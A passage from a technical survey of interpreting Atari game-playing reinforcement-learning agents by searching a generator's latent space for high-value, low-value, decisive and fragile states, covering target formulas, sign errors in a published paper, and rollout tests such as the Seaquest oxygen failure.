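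An experiment with sound shows the same trade-off. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects singing in 1.6-second music clips. Their generator was a GAN, a network trained to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. They searched its 128-dimensional latent space for clips that the detector rated as singing, with a penalty equal to the one above when all standard deviations are fixed at 1. They tried 27 combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, with 50 random starting points for each.

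The best combination raised the detector's response effectively while changing the starting clips only slightly. The worst produced nearly empty spectrograms (pictures of sound energy by pitch and time) with peaks about ten times as strong as any in real music. The detector's response to these clips reached 78, far above its response to real ones. Such extreme responses are a sign of fooling examples. If the penalty is instead too strong, Mishra and colleagues expect realistic clips with weaker responses than the best real ones.

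A strong penalty can also make the results too similar, because it pulls every starting point toward the origin. If the search starts each of the 100 means at a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the penalty on the means initially totals about 50. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) describes the same pull in searches over pixels, where a Gaussian penalty shrinks the picture slightly toward the origin at every step.

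No single weight $\alpha$ suits every game. Pong's Q-values vary over a much smaller range than those of a game where the agent scores constantly, so the same $\alpha$ restrains a Pong search more. A simple correction is to divide the target by its standard deviation over recorded frames, which puts a weight of 0.1 on the same scale in both games.

### Targets for high and low value

The simplest target is the Q-value of one action. To find screens where the agent rates "left" highly, the search minimizes $-Q_{\text{left}}$. Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to maximizing an image classifier's confidence in one class. However, a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, whereas Q-values can all be high at once. The search would therefore rank a screen with Q-values of 3.0 for "left" and 3.1 for "right" above one with 1.5 and 0.2, although the agent goes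 right on the first screen and left on the second.

The target $T^-$ finds states where even the best action has a low Q-value, so that the agent rates every option as poor. It uses a soft maximum:

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

The soft maximum is a weighted average of the Q-values in which higher values get more weight. A larger $\beta$ gives the top value more influence. For three actions with Q-values of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4, the soft maximum is 1.86 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.08 at $\beta = 10$. An ordinary maximum would pass the gradient through the top action alone, so the search could lower that action's value while the second-highest stayed high. With the soft maximum, the search also lowers the values close to the top one.

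When $\beta$ is small, raising the value of the worst action can lower the soft maximum, because that action gains weight in the average. In the same example at $\beta = 1$, raising the worst value from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the soft maximum from 1.863 to 1.859. A search for states with no good option would thus be pushed slightly toward states where the worst action has a higher value. At $\beta = 10$ the effect is negligible. Since $\beta$ multiplies Q-values, a suitable setting also depends on their scale in each game.

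$T^+$ is the counterpart for high values. It uses a soft minimum to raise the Q-value of the worst action, so it finds states that the agent rates as good whatever it does next. One example would be a Pong frame in which the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, since no joystick move can change the outcome. A state that is excellent only if the agent picks the right move does not qualify, even if its best Q-value is higher.

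Rupprecht and colleagues also use the sum of all the Q-values to measure the expected reward after a random action. $S^+$ finds states with a high sum, and $S^-$ finds states with a low one. The sum has no sharpness setting, but many good actions can outweigh a terrible one. In Seaquest, which has 18 actions, a state with 17 values of 3 and one of −5 has a sum of 46, while a state with 18 values of 2 has a sum of 36. A search with $S^+$ favors the first state, while a search with $T^+$ favors the second. The sum of 18 Q-values also changes 18 times as fast as their average, so the penalty has far less influence unless the researcher raises $\alpha$ to match.

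An actor-critic agent has no Q-values to combine, but the search can maximize the critic's value to find high-value states and minimize it to find low-value ones. To target a single action, the search should use the actor's raw score for that action, before the network converts scores to probabilities. Mishra and colleagues first tried to maximize the output probability of their singing detector, but it reached 0 or 1 within a few steps, the gradient vanished and the search stopped, so they switched to the raw score.

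### Getting the signs right

The signs that Rupprecht and colleagues printed in 2019 do not all work with gradient descent. Their single-action target has a minus sign, so minimizing it raises the Q-value as intended. $T^-$ also works as printed, because minimizing a soft maximum lowers the best value. But they define

$$T^+(q) = -T^-(-q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{-\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta q_k}},$$

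which is a soft minimum with a positive sign. Gradient descent would lower the worst Q-value, whereas their text describes maximizing it. $S^+$ and $S^-$ have the same problem: as printed, they are quantities to maximize, and descent would swap their results. So would the target for decisive states, which subtracts $T^+$ from $T^-$.

The published images fit the descriptions in words, so the error is probably in the notation and not in the searches themselves. With one rule for all targets, to minimize the quantity in the last column, the signs are consistent:

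| Target | States it finds | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Single action $a$ | Action $a$ has a high Q-value | $-q_a$ |
| $T^-$ | Even the best action has a low Q-value | Soft maximum of $q$ |
| $T^+$ | Even the worst action has a high Q-value | −(soft minimum of $q$) |
| $S^-$ | The Q-values have a low sum | $\sum_i q_i$ |
| $S^+$ | The Q-values have a high sum | $-\sum_i q_i$ |

A sign error in $T^+$ is easy to miss by eye because the search would still return plausible states. These would be states with one very bad action, which can look like tense moments of play and might be mistaken for high-value states. Comparing the Q-values before and after the search reveals the error.

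### What the searches produced in Atari games

Rupprecht and colleagues ran the method on 50 Atari games. Their main examples for these targets are single images, which they interpret as follows:

| Game | Target | Their reading of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | $T^+$ | Scoring a point |
| Space Invaders | $T^+$ | Shooting an enemy |
| Enduro, a racing game | $T^+$ | Overtaking an opponent |
| Kung Fu Master, a fighting game | $T^+$ | An easy situation with many points to score |
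| Kung Fu Master | $T^-$ | No enemies |
| Seaquest | $T^-$ | Out of oxygen |
| Beamrider, a space shooter | "Left" | Avoiding an enemy |

The high-value images all show the agent about to score. This fits the agents' horizon of about 20 decisions, or 1.3 seconds of play. A search for high values is unlikely to find a strong position that would not lead to points for another ten seconds.

One low-value image shows a Seaquest submarine about to blow up, and the other shows a Kung Fu Master player with nobody to fight. The agent's Q-values need not distinguish between these situations, because running out of oxygen only stops the agent from earning points, and a quiet stretch with nothing to shoot also brings no points for the next second or two. A low Q-value therefore means that the agent expects little reward soon, whether or not it is in danger. Finding out what the oxygen screens revealed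 about the Seaquest agent required further tests in the real game.

Rupprecht and colleagues write that the agent rates moving left as its best choice in the Beamrider image, but the target guarantees only a high Q-value for "left". Another action could have a higher Q-value, which is a weakness of every single-action search. They do not report the full list of Q-values for the generated frame, which would show whether "left" was the highest.

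One well-chosen image could be a lucky find, so their supplement shows four random samples for each search, all with the same settings. It contains 45 sets from 44 games. Five of the sets use the target for decisive states, and the rest divide as follows:

| Target | Sets | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | 15 | Alien, Amidar, Asteroids, Breakout, Carnival, Elevator Action, Frostbite, Krull, Kung Fu Master, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Tutankham, Wizard of Wor |
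| $S^+$ | 9 | Air Raid, Berzerk, Bowling, Boxing, Chopper Command, Enduro, H.E.R.O., James Bond, Venture |
| $T^+$ | 6 | Atlantis, Bank Heist, Beamrider, Demon Attack, Freeway, River Raid |
| $T^-$ | 6 | Asterix, Battlezone, Breakout, Crazy Climber, Montezuma's Revenge, Video Pinball |
| $S^-$ | 4 | Assault, Gopher, Kangaroo, Pooyan |

The researchers sampled the images in each set at random rather than picking the best ones, but they did choose the target for each game, to avoid meaningless ones such as unused buttons. The gallery is good evidence that the generator can draw many games with the same settings. It is weaker evidence about what the agents value, because nearly every game appears with only one target. To see what a high value looks like in Bowling, for example, a reader would need to compare the four high-value screens with low-value ones or with random screens from the same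 generator. Among the main examples, only Kung Fu Master has both a $T^+$ and a $T^-$ image.

The method produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN had no meaningful policy in that game, so an image alone is little evidence of what an agent has learned. If an agent has hardly ever received a reward, its Q-values may be close to zero everywhere, with small random differences. Gradient descent will follow those differences as readily as meaningful ones, and the generator will make the result look like the game. Before interpreting a low-value image, a researcher should check how widely the agent's Q-values vary over recorded frames and whether they predict the rewards that follow.

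### Settings that the paper leaves out

Rupprecht and colleagues give detailed settings for training the generator but few for the search. They do not report the penalty weight $\alpha$, the sharpness $\beta$, the step size, the number of steps or the stopping rule. They mention starting from a random vector but do not explain how they set the initial standard deviations. They also do not list the Q-values of the generated frames, so a reader cannot tell how extreme the agent's value estimates are for those frames.

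Anyone repeating the work has to choose these settings, and the choice affects the results. Mishra and colleagues treated the step size and the number of steps as controls on diversity, since a short search with small steps stays near its random starting point and a long one may reach the same optimum from everywhere. To choose among their 27 combinations, they compared the detector's responses to 50 generated clips with its responses to the 50 real clips that it rated highest. Their score is

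$$D = (m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses, for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) clips. Lower is better.

The same score works for Q-values. Suppose the 50 highest-valued recorded frames have a mean value of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Generated frames with a mean of 9.0 and the same standard deviation score 25, which suggests that they are fooling examples. Generated frames with a mean of 2.0 score 4, which suggests that the penalty is too strong or the search stopped too early. In Atari, the recorded frames should come from separate moments of play, because 50 consecutive frames may all show the same event.

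The score favors searches that match the recorded extremes, but one reason to search is to find states missing from the recording. A Q-value more extreme than those recorded is therefore a reason to examine a frame more closely, but not enough to reject it. Mishra and colleagues checked their ranking by eye on only a few examples and left listening tests for later.

### Signs of a failed search

**Impossible Q-values.** Some Q-values are too extreme for any real state. If training limited each reward to between −1 and 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, no state can be worth more than 20 at a discount factor of 0.95. In most games the true limit is much lower. If Pong points come at least 20 decisions apart, the most that a state can be worth is

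$$1 + 0.95^{20} + 0.95^{40} + \cdots \approx 1.56.$$

A Q-value of 5 for a generated Pong screen is certainly an overestimate. Seaquest has no negative rewards, so true values cannot fall below zero, and a $T^-$ search that continues below zero can find only screens that the network underrates. More generally, searching for extreme values favors states where the network's error is in the direction of the search, just as the maximum in Q-learning favors estimates that are too high. Stopping the search at the most extreme value seen in play limits this effect, but it also misses states that really are more extreme.

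**Near-identical samples.** If a search produces twenty similar images, the agent may give extreme values to only one kind of state, or the search may keep returning to one place. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) used a generator of realistic faces to study units in an image classifier, and repeated runs gave similar but not identical pictures. Those runs differed only in the generator's noise input, so they showed a limited range of the possible results. Starting from widely separated latent points is a better test of whether other kinds of state also get extreme values. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) recounts how Nguyen and colleagues, who had introduced latent search for image classifiers, later added a little random noise at every step and a learned model of realistic latent codes to get more varied images.

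The score $D$ is poor at detecting duplicates. In the example above, 50 copies of one frame with a Q-value of 4.1 would score 0.05, which is nearly perfect. The researcher has to compare the pictures or their latent vectors instead.

The search may barely move, so that the final image is almost the same as the starting one. The image will still look like the game, and a viewer can easily invent a reason why the agent rates it highly. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* altered the weights of one unit step by step and reports that, beyond a certain amount of damage, the search could no longer leave the latent point that its penalty favored. With a game-playing agent, a very strong penalty or a vanishing gradient could have the same effect. Saving the first and last frames of every run, along with their Q-values, makes these cases easy to find and remove before anyone interprets the images.

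## Searching for decisive and fragile choices

A search has to compare the Q-values within a state to show how much the agent's choice of action matters, because the targets for high and low value do not show this. It can use the spread (highest minus lowest) or the top-two gap (highest minus second highest).

The gap is never larger than the spread, so a state with a tiny spread is always fragile. A state with a large spread can have either a large or a tiny gap, and the published target for decisive states does not distinguish between the two.

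### The target for decisive states

Rupprecht and colleagues call this target $T^\pm$. It is the soft maximum of the Q-values minus their soft minimum:

$$T^\pm(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}} - \frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{-\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta q_k}}.$$

The difference is zero when all Q-values are equal and generally grows as the best and worst move apart. The researchers describe maximizing it to find states with a clearly right and a clearly wrong action, but the printed formula has the same sign problem as $T^+$. The quantity to minimize is $-T^\pm$, because gradient descent on $T^\pm$ would pull all the Q-values together and find states where no action matters much, such as a Pong frame in which the ball has just left the agent's paddle.

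Even with the right sign, the target cannot tell a clear choice from a near tie at the top. Take an agent with three actions and set $\beta = 1$:

| State | Q-values | Spread | Top-two gap | $T^\pm$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good action | 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.72 |
| Two good actions | 5.0, 4.9, 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.77 |
| No bad action | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The search slightly favors the state with two good actions, although the agent's choice there depends on a difference of 0.1. A sharper soft maximum does not help, since at $\beta = 10$ the first two scores are 3.98 and 3.97.

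This happens because subtracting every Q-value from the same number leaves $T^\pm$ unchanged. For example, subtracting 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0 from 6 gives 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0. A state with the first set of Q-values has one good action and two bad ones, but it gets the same score as a state with the second set, which has two good actions and one bad one.

The search also has little tendency to break a tie once it reaches one. In the state with two good actions, $T^\pm$ rises by about 0.61 per unit increase in the best Q-value and by 0.52 per unit increase in the second best, so the gradient pushes both up at similar rates. Searching with $T^\pm$ finds a state where the agent rates at least one action as a serious mistake, but there may be several good alternatives to that action.

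### The screens it produced

In the underwater game Name This Game, the search returned a screen with the player near the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, it returned a player with little health left and enemies closing in from both sides. Rupprecht and colleagues comment that the order of attack is critical in that state. In their supplement, the sets that use this target cover Centipede, Gravitar, Name This Game, Phoenix and Star Gunner.

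The Kung Fu Master screen fits two readings. The agent may rate attacking the left enemy first far above everything else, which would mean it strongly prefers one order of attack. It may also rate attacking left and attacking right almost equally, with standing still far below both, which would mean it hardly cares about the order. Telling which reading is right would require the Q-values, which the researchers did not publish.

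They also applied $T^\pm$ to a ready-made Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm, using a new generator with the same settings. The generated screens showed low oxygen or enemies close to the submarine. The researchers interpreted these as states that could turn out well or badly, because the submarine could either surface or suffocate, and either shoot the enemy or die. Image quality was almost the same as for the DQN, which is good evidence that the generator does not depend on one training algorithm.

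Interpreting $T^\pm$ in terms of reward is less secure. This agent has no Q-values, so the meaning of $T^\pm$ depends on which of its outputs the researchers put into the formula, which they do not specify. If they used the actor's probabilities, or the raw scores from which they are computed, a large difference shows that the agent strongly prefers one action to another, but not how much reward it expects from either.

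### Other measures of a decisive state

The spread is older than deep reinforcement learning. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used it to decide when a trained agent should give a learner its limited advice. In Pac-Man the spread was low for most of an episode and peaked occasionally, and the teacher saved its advice for the peaks. They credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to approximate how confident a learner was. The two uses differ in whose Q-values go into the formula. A large spread suggests that the state is important if the Q-values come from a fully trained teacher, but may only reflect the learner's confidence if they come from a half-trained learner. The agents that researchers most want to examine are often between these two stages of training.

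Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average one. A state is critical by their definition if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

exceeds a chosen threshold, where $m$ is the number of actions. This is the agent's estimate of the cost of acting at random for one step. They also gave a definition for agents that output probabilities, in which a state is critical if the entropy

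$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

is below a threshold. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely.

In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) measured how critical a state is by the variance of its Q-values, weighting every action equally. They derived this variance as the amount by which choosing an action reduces uncertainty about the final return. They counted the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. In Breakout, these included frames where the paddle had to move immediately to reach the ball, but not a later frame where the paddle was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did.

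These measures have the following values for the three example states. The entropy row uses probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, since a DQN outputs only Q-values.

| Measure | One good action | Two good actions | No bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus average | 2.60 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 3.39 | 3.47 | 0.007 |
| Entropy | 0.19 | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Like $T^\pm$, the variance can't distinguish a state with one good action from a state with one bad action. Best minus average can, and the gap between the two states widens with more actions. Suppose that one of Seaquest's 18 actions has a Q-value of 5 and the other 17 have a Q-value of 1. The spread is 4, the variance is 0.84 and the best action beats the average by 3.78. If instead 17 actions have a value of 5 and one has a value of 1, the spread and the variance stay the same, but the best action beats the average by only 0.22.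 A random move is nearly always a mistake in the first state but nearly always harmless in the second. Best minus average is therefore the better target when searching for states where the agent has to take one particular action.

Entropy also separates the examples, but the result depends on the scale of the Q-values and on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible. Such an agent learns to act randomly where the choice is unimportant, so low entropy is a sign that the choice matters. An agent trained only for reward can end up almost deterministic everywhere, and every state would then count as critical. Even with their own agents, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value measure more reliable.

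Some recent work looks for states where the agent is undecided and the decision may matter, which Huang and colleagues' definition of a critical state excludes. *CARL* (2025) treats high action entropy as the mark of a critical state. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a robot's policy and measures how much they disagree. The candidates agreed while the arm moved through free space and diverged just before it grasped an object. Because these definitions select opposite kinds of states, a report of "critical states" needs to include the formula used to find them.

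### Whether a large spread means that much is at stake

Several experiments have compared measures of this kind with what happens in the environment.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures how much discounted reward an agent loses when random actions replace its next 1 to 32 actions, starting from games of Pong and Beamrider saved at chosen moments. It compares this loss with the spread in Q-values for one agent, and with the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities for an actor-critic agent.

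The relationship between the measure of decisiveness and the loss from random actions was weak and noisy. In Beamrider, the actor-critic agent could take up to four random actions in many of the states its outputs marked as most decisive and lose almost nothing. In Pong, the loss did not even rise steadily with the measure, although the agent scored 20 or 21 points out of a possible 21. An agent can evidently play very well even when its outputs are a poor guide to which states are decisive.

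The measure was still somewhat informative. Just before the agent died in Beamrider, the measure ranked in the top 5% of all moments in 47% of cases for the actor-critic agent and 22% for the agent with Q-values, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This makes it useful for choosing which moments a person should watch, but less reliable for a latent search, which selects the most extreme values whether they reflect real danger or a false alarm.

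Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, point out that a state can have a large spread and still offer several good actions. They took runs of a lunar lander recorded throughout training and ranked them by average spread. The top five runs all reached the 1,000-step time limit, with an average reward of 117. Multiplying the spread by a measure of the policy's confidence, which should reduce the weight of near ties, raised the average reward only to 121. Multiplying it by the estimated value of the state raised it to 207. They wanted to find successful runs, so this does not directly test decisiveness, but it shows that a large spread is not a sign that the agent is playing well.

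Decisive states are not necessarily dangerous ones either. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a DQN that drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. A search program controlled the eight nearest cars and tried to cause a crash. In one version, the researchers rewarded the program for reaching states with a large value of best minus average. (They refer to this as the variance of the Q-values, but their formula is the one from Huang and colleagues.)

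The crashes the method found contained only slightly more unsafe driving than those from a simple baseline that used the distance to the car ahead. A classifier trained on people's judgments of danger did better, raising the median share of unsafe moments from 21% to 32% in one test.

Du and Driggs-Campbell explain the poor result with two situations. A car boxed in on three sides at a safe distance has one good action, holding its speed, so the state is decisive but not dangerous. When a crash is unavoidable, every action has about the same low value, so the most dangerous states are not decisive. A researcher looking for danger should therefore run a low-value search such as $T^-$ alongside $T^\pm$, which misses states where every action is bad.

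### A target for near ties

Minimizing $T^\pm$ finds some fragile states, but only those where all the actions are nearly equal. To find a near tie between two good actions, the target has to use the top two Q-values directly. Write $q_{(1)}$ and $q_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest values and $q_{(m)}$ for the lowest. One suitable quantity to minimize is

$$F(q) = \left(q_{(1)} - q_{(2)}\right)^2 - \kappa\left(\frac{q_{(1)} + q_{(2)}}{2} - q_{(m)}\right).$$

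This formula is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment. The first term favors states where the two best actions have nearly equal values. The second favors states where the average of those values is well above the value of the worst action, so that choosing badly would lose a lot of value. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $F$ is 13.4 for the state with one good action, −2.0 for the state with two good actions and −0.07 for the state with no bad action. With $\kappa = 0$, the search accepts any state where the two best actions are nearly tied.

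Squaring the gap helps keep the search from jumping back and forth across a tie between the two actions. The gradient of the plain gap has the same size however close the tie is and reverses when the actions swap places, while the gradient of the squared gap shrinks to zero at the tie. A large $\kappa$ can make the search widen the distance to the worst action without closing the gap. The final gap should be small compared with those in recorded frames.

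Some near ties are trivial. In Seaquest, "up" and "up with fire" can lead to almost the same result. A researcher can remove these ties by taking the higher of the two Q-values, with fire and without, for each direction of movement and then comparing directions.

### How small the gaps usually are

Near ties are common in trained Atari agents. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, cite measurements of a double DQN on Seaquest whose Q-values averaged 15, with an average gap of only 0.04 between the top two actions. Small gaps are to be expected because an action lasts about a fifteenth of a second and the agent can usually correct a poor one with the next. Most of a Q-value reflects the state rather than the action, so small errors in the Q-values can determine which action the agent chooses.

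*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) models each estimate as the true value plus random noise. Even if the noise is zero on average, it can reverse the order of two close actions. Suppose that each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is less than 1% of a Q-value of 15. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.04, the agent then picks the worse one 39% of the time. The true rate may be lower because real errors are partly shared between the actions in a state, and shared errors cancel out.

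The choice can also depend on when training stopped. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared Atari agents before and after a single training update. A double DQN changed its preferred action in about 9% of states. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. The changes continued late in training, when scores had stopped improving.

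Most of the switches were between actions that are not equivalent, so interchangeable actions explain little of this. Small gaps between action values explain more. A training method that lowers the values of all but the best action widened the gaps and made the switches much less frequent. Nagarajan and colleagues also widened the gaps, relative to the average Q-value, in a large majority of 57 games by adding one layer to the end of the network. A fragile state can therefore result from the training method rather than from any difficulty in the game.

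In a latent search, small errors by the generator matter more than usual, since shifting one Q-value by 0.05 can reverse the agent's choice in an average Seaquest state. A researcher should also run each fragile screen through several saved versions of the agent from late in training. If they all rate the same two actions as nearly equal, the tie is a stable feature of what the agent has learned, but if each version rates a different action well above the others, the tie in the final version is an accident.

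### How much the picture has to change

A small gap is only half of what makes a choice fragile. The other half is how strongly the Q-values respond to changes in the picture. For a small change, the distance to the nearest picture on which the agent switches to its second choice is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{q_{(1)} - q_{(2)}}{\lVert \nabla_s (q_{(1)} - q_{(2)}) \rVert},$$

where the denominator is the rate at which the gap changes along the most sensitive direction in pixel space. A gap of 0.04 with a rate of 0.01 gives a distance of 4. A gap of 0.4 with a rate of 1 gives a distance of 0.4, so the state with the larger gap is the more fragile one.

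Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied these sensitive directions in four Atari games. For a frame $s$ on which the agent chooses $a^*$, the method looks for the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$\max_a Q(s + \epsilon w, a) - Q(s + \epsilon w, a^*).$$

This is how far the original choice falls behind the new best action after a change of size $\epsilon$. Korkmaz approximated the direction with a gradient at each frame, then combined the frames from ten episodes into the single direction they had most in common. That direction has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. For a normally trained Pong agent, the picture highlighted the strip where the agent's paddle moves.

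To test whether the direction was stable, Korkmaz compared separate runs of the same agent on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the direction from one run captures the sensitivity in the other as well as possible. The score was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in Bank Heist, 0.77 in Road Runner and 0.49 in Pong. A single direction therefore describes the Freeway agent's sensitivity across runs much better than the Pong agent's.

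Korkmaz also examined agents trained to resist misleading changes to their input. These agents still had sensitive directions, but in different parts of the screen. In Road Runner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied much more from state to state than that of normally trained agents. An average over recorded frames could hide isolated peaks in sensitivity, and a targeted search might find them.

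The directions consist of arbitrary pixel changes, many of which could never occur in the game. A latent search can measure the gradient with respect to the latent numbers instead of the pixels, which limits it to changes the generator can produce. A small distance then means that a slight, game-like change, such as moving an enemy a little, would alter the agent's choice. This variant is also a construction, and it works only as well as the generator does.

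### Forcing each action to find out what a tie means

A near tie can have several causes. Both actions may be good, as when two routes around an enemy are equally safe. Both may be hopeless because the submarine is about to explode. Or one may be much better, but the agent has not learned to tell them apart. Only the last case is a flaw in the agent's judgment of that state, although earlier mistakes may have led to a hopeless state.

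The Q-values give a first hint, since two good actions should have high values and two hopeless ones low values. But they cannot reveal a difference that the agent has failed to learn. For that, a researcher has to try the actions in the real game:

1. Find recorded moments that resemble the generated screen and have a similar near tie. The emulator cannot start from a generated picture, so it needs a saved state from real play.
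2. Load the saved state and force the first of the two actions for one decision. Then let the agent play on and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Load the same state and do this for the second action, and then for all the others.
4. Repeat the comparison from many similar saved states. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so repeating it from one state may only reproduce the same result.

| Rewards after the two tied actions | Rewards after the other actions | Likely meaning |
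|---|---|---|
| Both high and about equal | No higher | Both actions are good |
| Both low and about equal | Also low | The state is hopeless for this agent |
| Both low and about equal | One clearly higher | The agent overlooks a better action |
| Clearly different | No higher than the better of the two | The agent cannot tell which of the two is better |

The runs can be short. Grushin and colleagues show that if rewards are spread evenly over time, stopping after $h$ decisions misses a share $\gamma^h$ of the total discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, 59 decisions, or about four seconds of play, capture 95% of it. To test whether the agent survives, a researcher should run the game for longer without discounting rewards.

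The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If the total reward varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 63 runs per action to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.04 would take about 9,800 runs per action, which is rarely worth the effort.

A single forced action may also have no visible effect because the agent corrects it at once. In Beamrider, one random action did the actor-critic agent very little harm except in the states that scored highest for decisiveness, while 16 in a row usually did some. Holding each action for four or eight decisions makes the differences between actions easier to see. However, this measures something slightly different from Q-values, which estimate how well the agent will do if it takes the action once and then plays as well as it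 can.

The result also depends on how the agent plays after the forced move. If going up would save the submarine but the agent dives again at the next decision, forcing "up" once will look useless, and the state will seem hopeless even though a better player could survive. Forcing the whole sequence of moves to the surface would show whether escape was possible.

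## Turning generated states into tested claims about the agent

A generated screen can suggest what is wrong with an agent, but only the agent's behavior in the real game can confirm it. Researchers using saliency maps have often skipped this check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on these maps. Forty of them explained the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

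Some of the claims were too vague to test. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. They recommend a fixed form for such claims, which states what feature is salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behavior results from that representation.

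They used this form to test a popular belief about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the tunnel was. When they changed the score displayed in Amidar, a maze game, the agent played worse by an amount that depended on the change, even though the saliency of the score stayed much the same.

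A claim based on a latent search also needs a comparison. It could read: "Searching for high Q-values returns low-oxygen screens more often than sampling at random from the same generator does. The agent has therefore not learned to connect low oxygen with going up. So when oxygen is low and a diver is aboard, it will not head for the surface." The last sentence is a prediction that rollouts can contradict.

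Rupprecht and colleagues report three flaws they found with generated images, one in Seaquest and two in a driving simulator. They describe rollouts for two of the three.

### Seaquest: an agent that suffocates

The Seaquest finding came from searches that maximized the Q-value of one action at a time. Many of the resulting screens showed a low oxygen bar for every action, not only for "up". Rupprecht and colleagues consider "up" the only sensible choice on such a screen, so they inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then ran the agent several times, and it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

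The rollouts are good evidence that the agent has a problem with oxygen. The images are weaker evidence of what the problem is, partly because a single-action search does not compare actions. On a screen from the "down" search, "up" may still have the highest Q-value, in which case the agent would go up.

Low-oxygen screens may also be common whatever the optimization target. Oxygen drains at a constant rate, so if the agent nearly always plays until it suffocates, about a quarter of its recorded frames show a bar less than a quarter full. A generator trained on those frames should produce such screens about as often. A set of 20 generated screens would then include five of them on average, and nine or more about 4% of the time. "Many samples" is therefore hard to interpret without a count and the corresponding figure for random draws.

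As Zahavy and colleagues point out, a submarine that surfaces with no diver aboard loses a life, so "up" is not always the right move when oxygen is low. Without a diver, the best plan may be to fetch one, which can mean going left, right or down. The number of divers aboard therefore matters as much as the oxygen bar in judging whether a high Q-value for "down" is a mistake.

The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied had partly learned this rule. Its value estimates correlated strongly with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. Without a diver, the DQN rose toward the surface as oxygen fell but stopped short of surfacing. With a diver, it usually kept shooting until oxygen was critically low and then went up to refill, although it sometimes surfaced too early. So a DQN can learn to refill its oxygen, at least imperfectly, and the type of network isn't enough to explain the agent's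 failure in the main study.

### Registering the danger without acting on it

The low-value search, $T^-$, complicates the inference. Its Seaquest example is a screen that Rupprecht and colleagues label "out of oxygen". An agent insensitive to the oxygen bar would give this screen a low value only if something else on it was responsible. The agent may therefore detect that the situation is bad without having learned how to respond.

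*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) describes a Seaquest agent with the same combination. The agent was a dueling DQN, which computes each Q-value from a state value shared by all actions and an advantage for each action. Saliency maps showed that the oxygen bar influenced the state value, yet the agent had never learned to surface. It stayed within a band of water and shot left or right at whatever appeared there. The example is independent, but Rosynski and colleagues also used saliency maps to infer what the agent had learned and did not test the inference by changing the oxygen level.

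An ordinary DQN can behave in the same way without two separate parts. Suppose it assigns values of 2.1 to "left" and 1.9 to "up" with full oxygen, and 0.6 and 0.4 with almost none. Both values have fallen by 1.5, so the agent's estimated return is much lower, but it still goes left.

A direct test would use the emulator. A researcher can load a saved moment of play, change only the oxygen level in the game's memory, and record the Q-values at each level from full to empty. Doing this with and without a diver aboard would separate several explanations:

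| What happens as oxygen falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No Q-value changes | The agent does not respond to the bar |
| All Q-values fall by about the same amount | It registers the danger but does not connect it with an action |
| "Up" overtakes the other actions only when the bar is almost empty | It responds too late |
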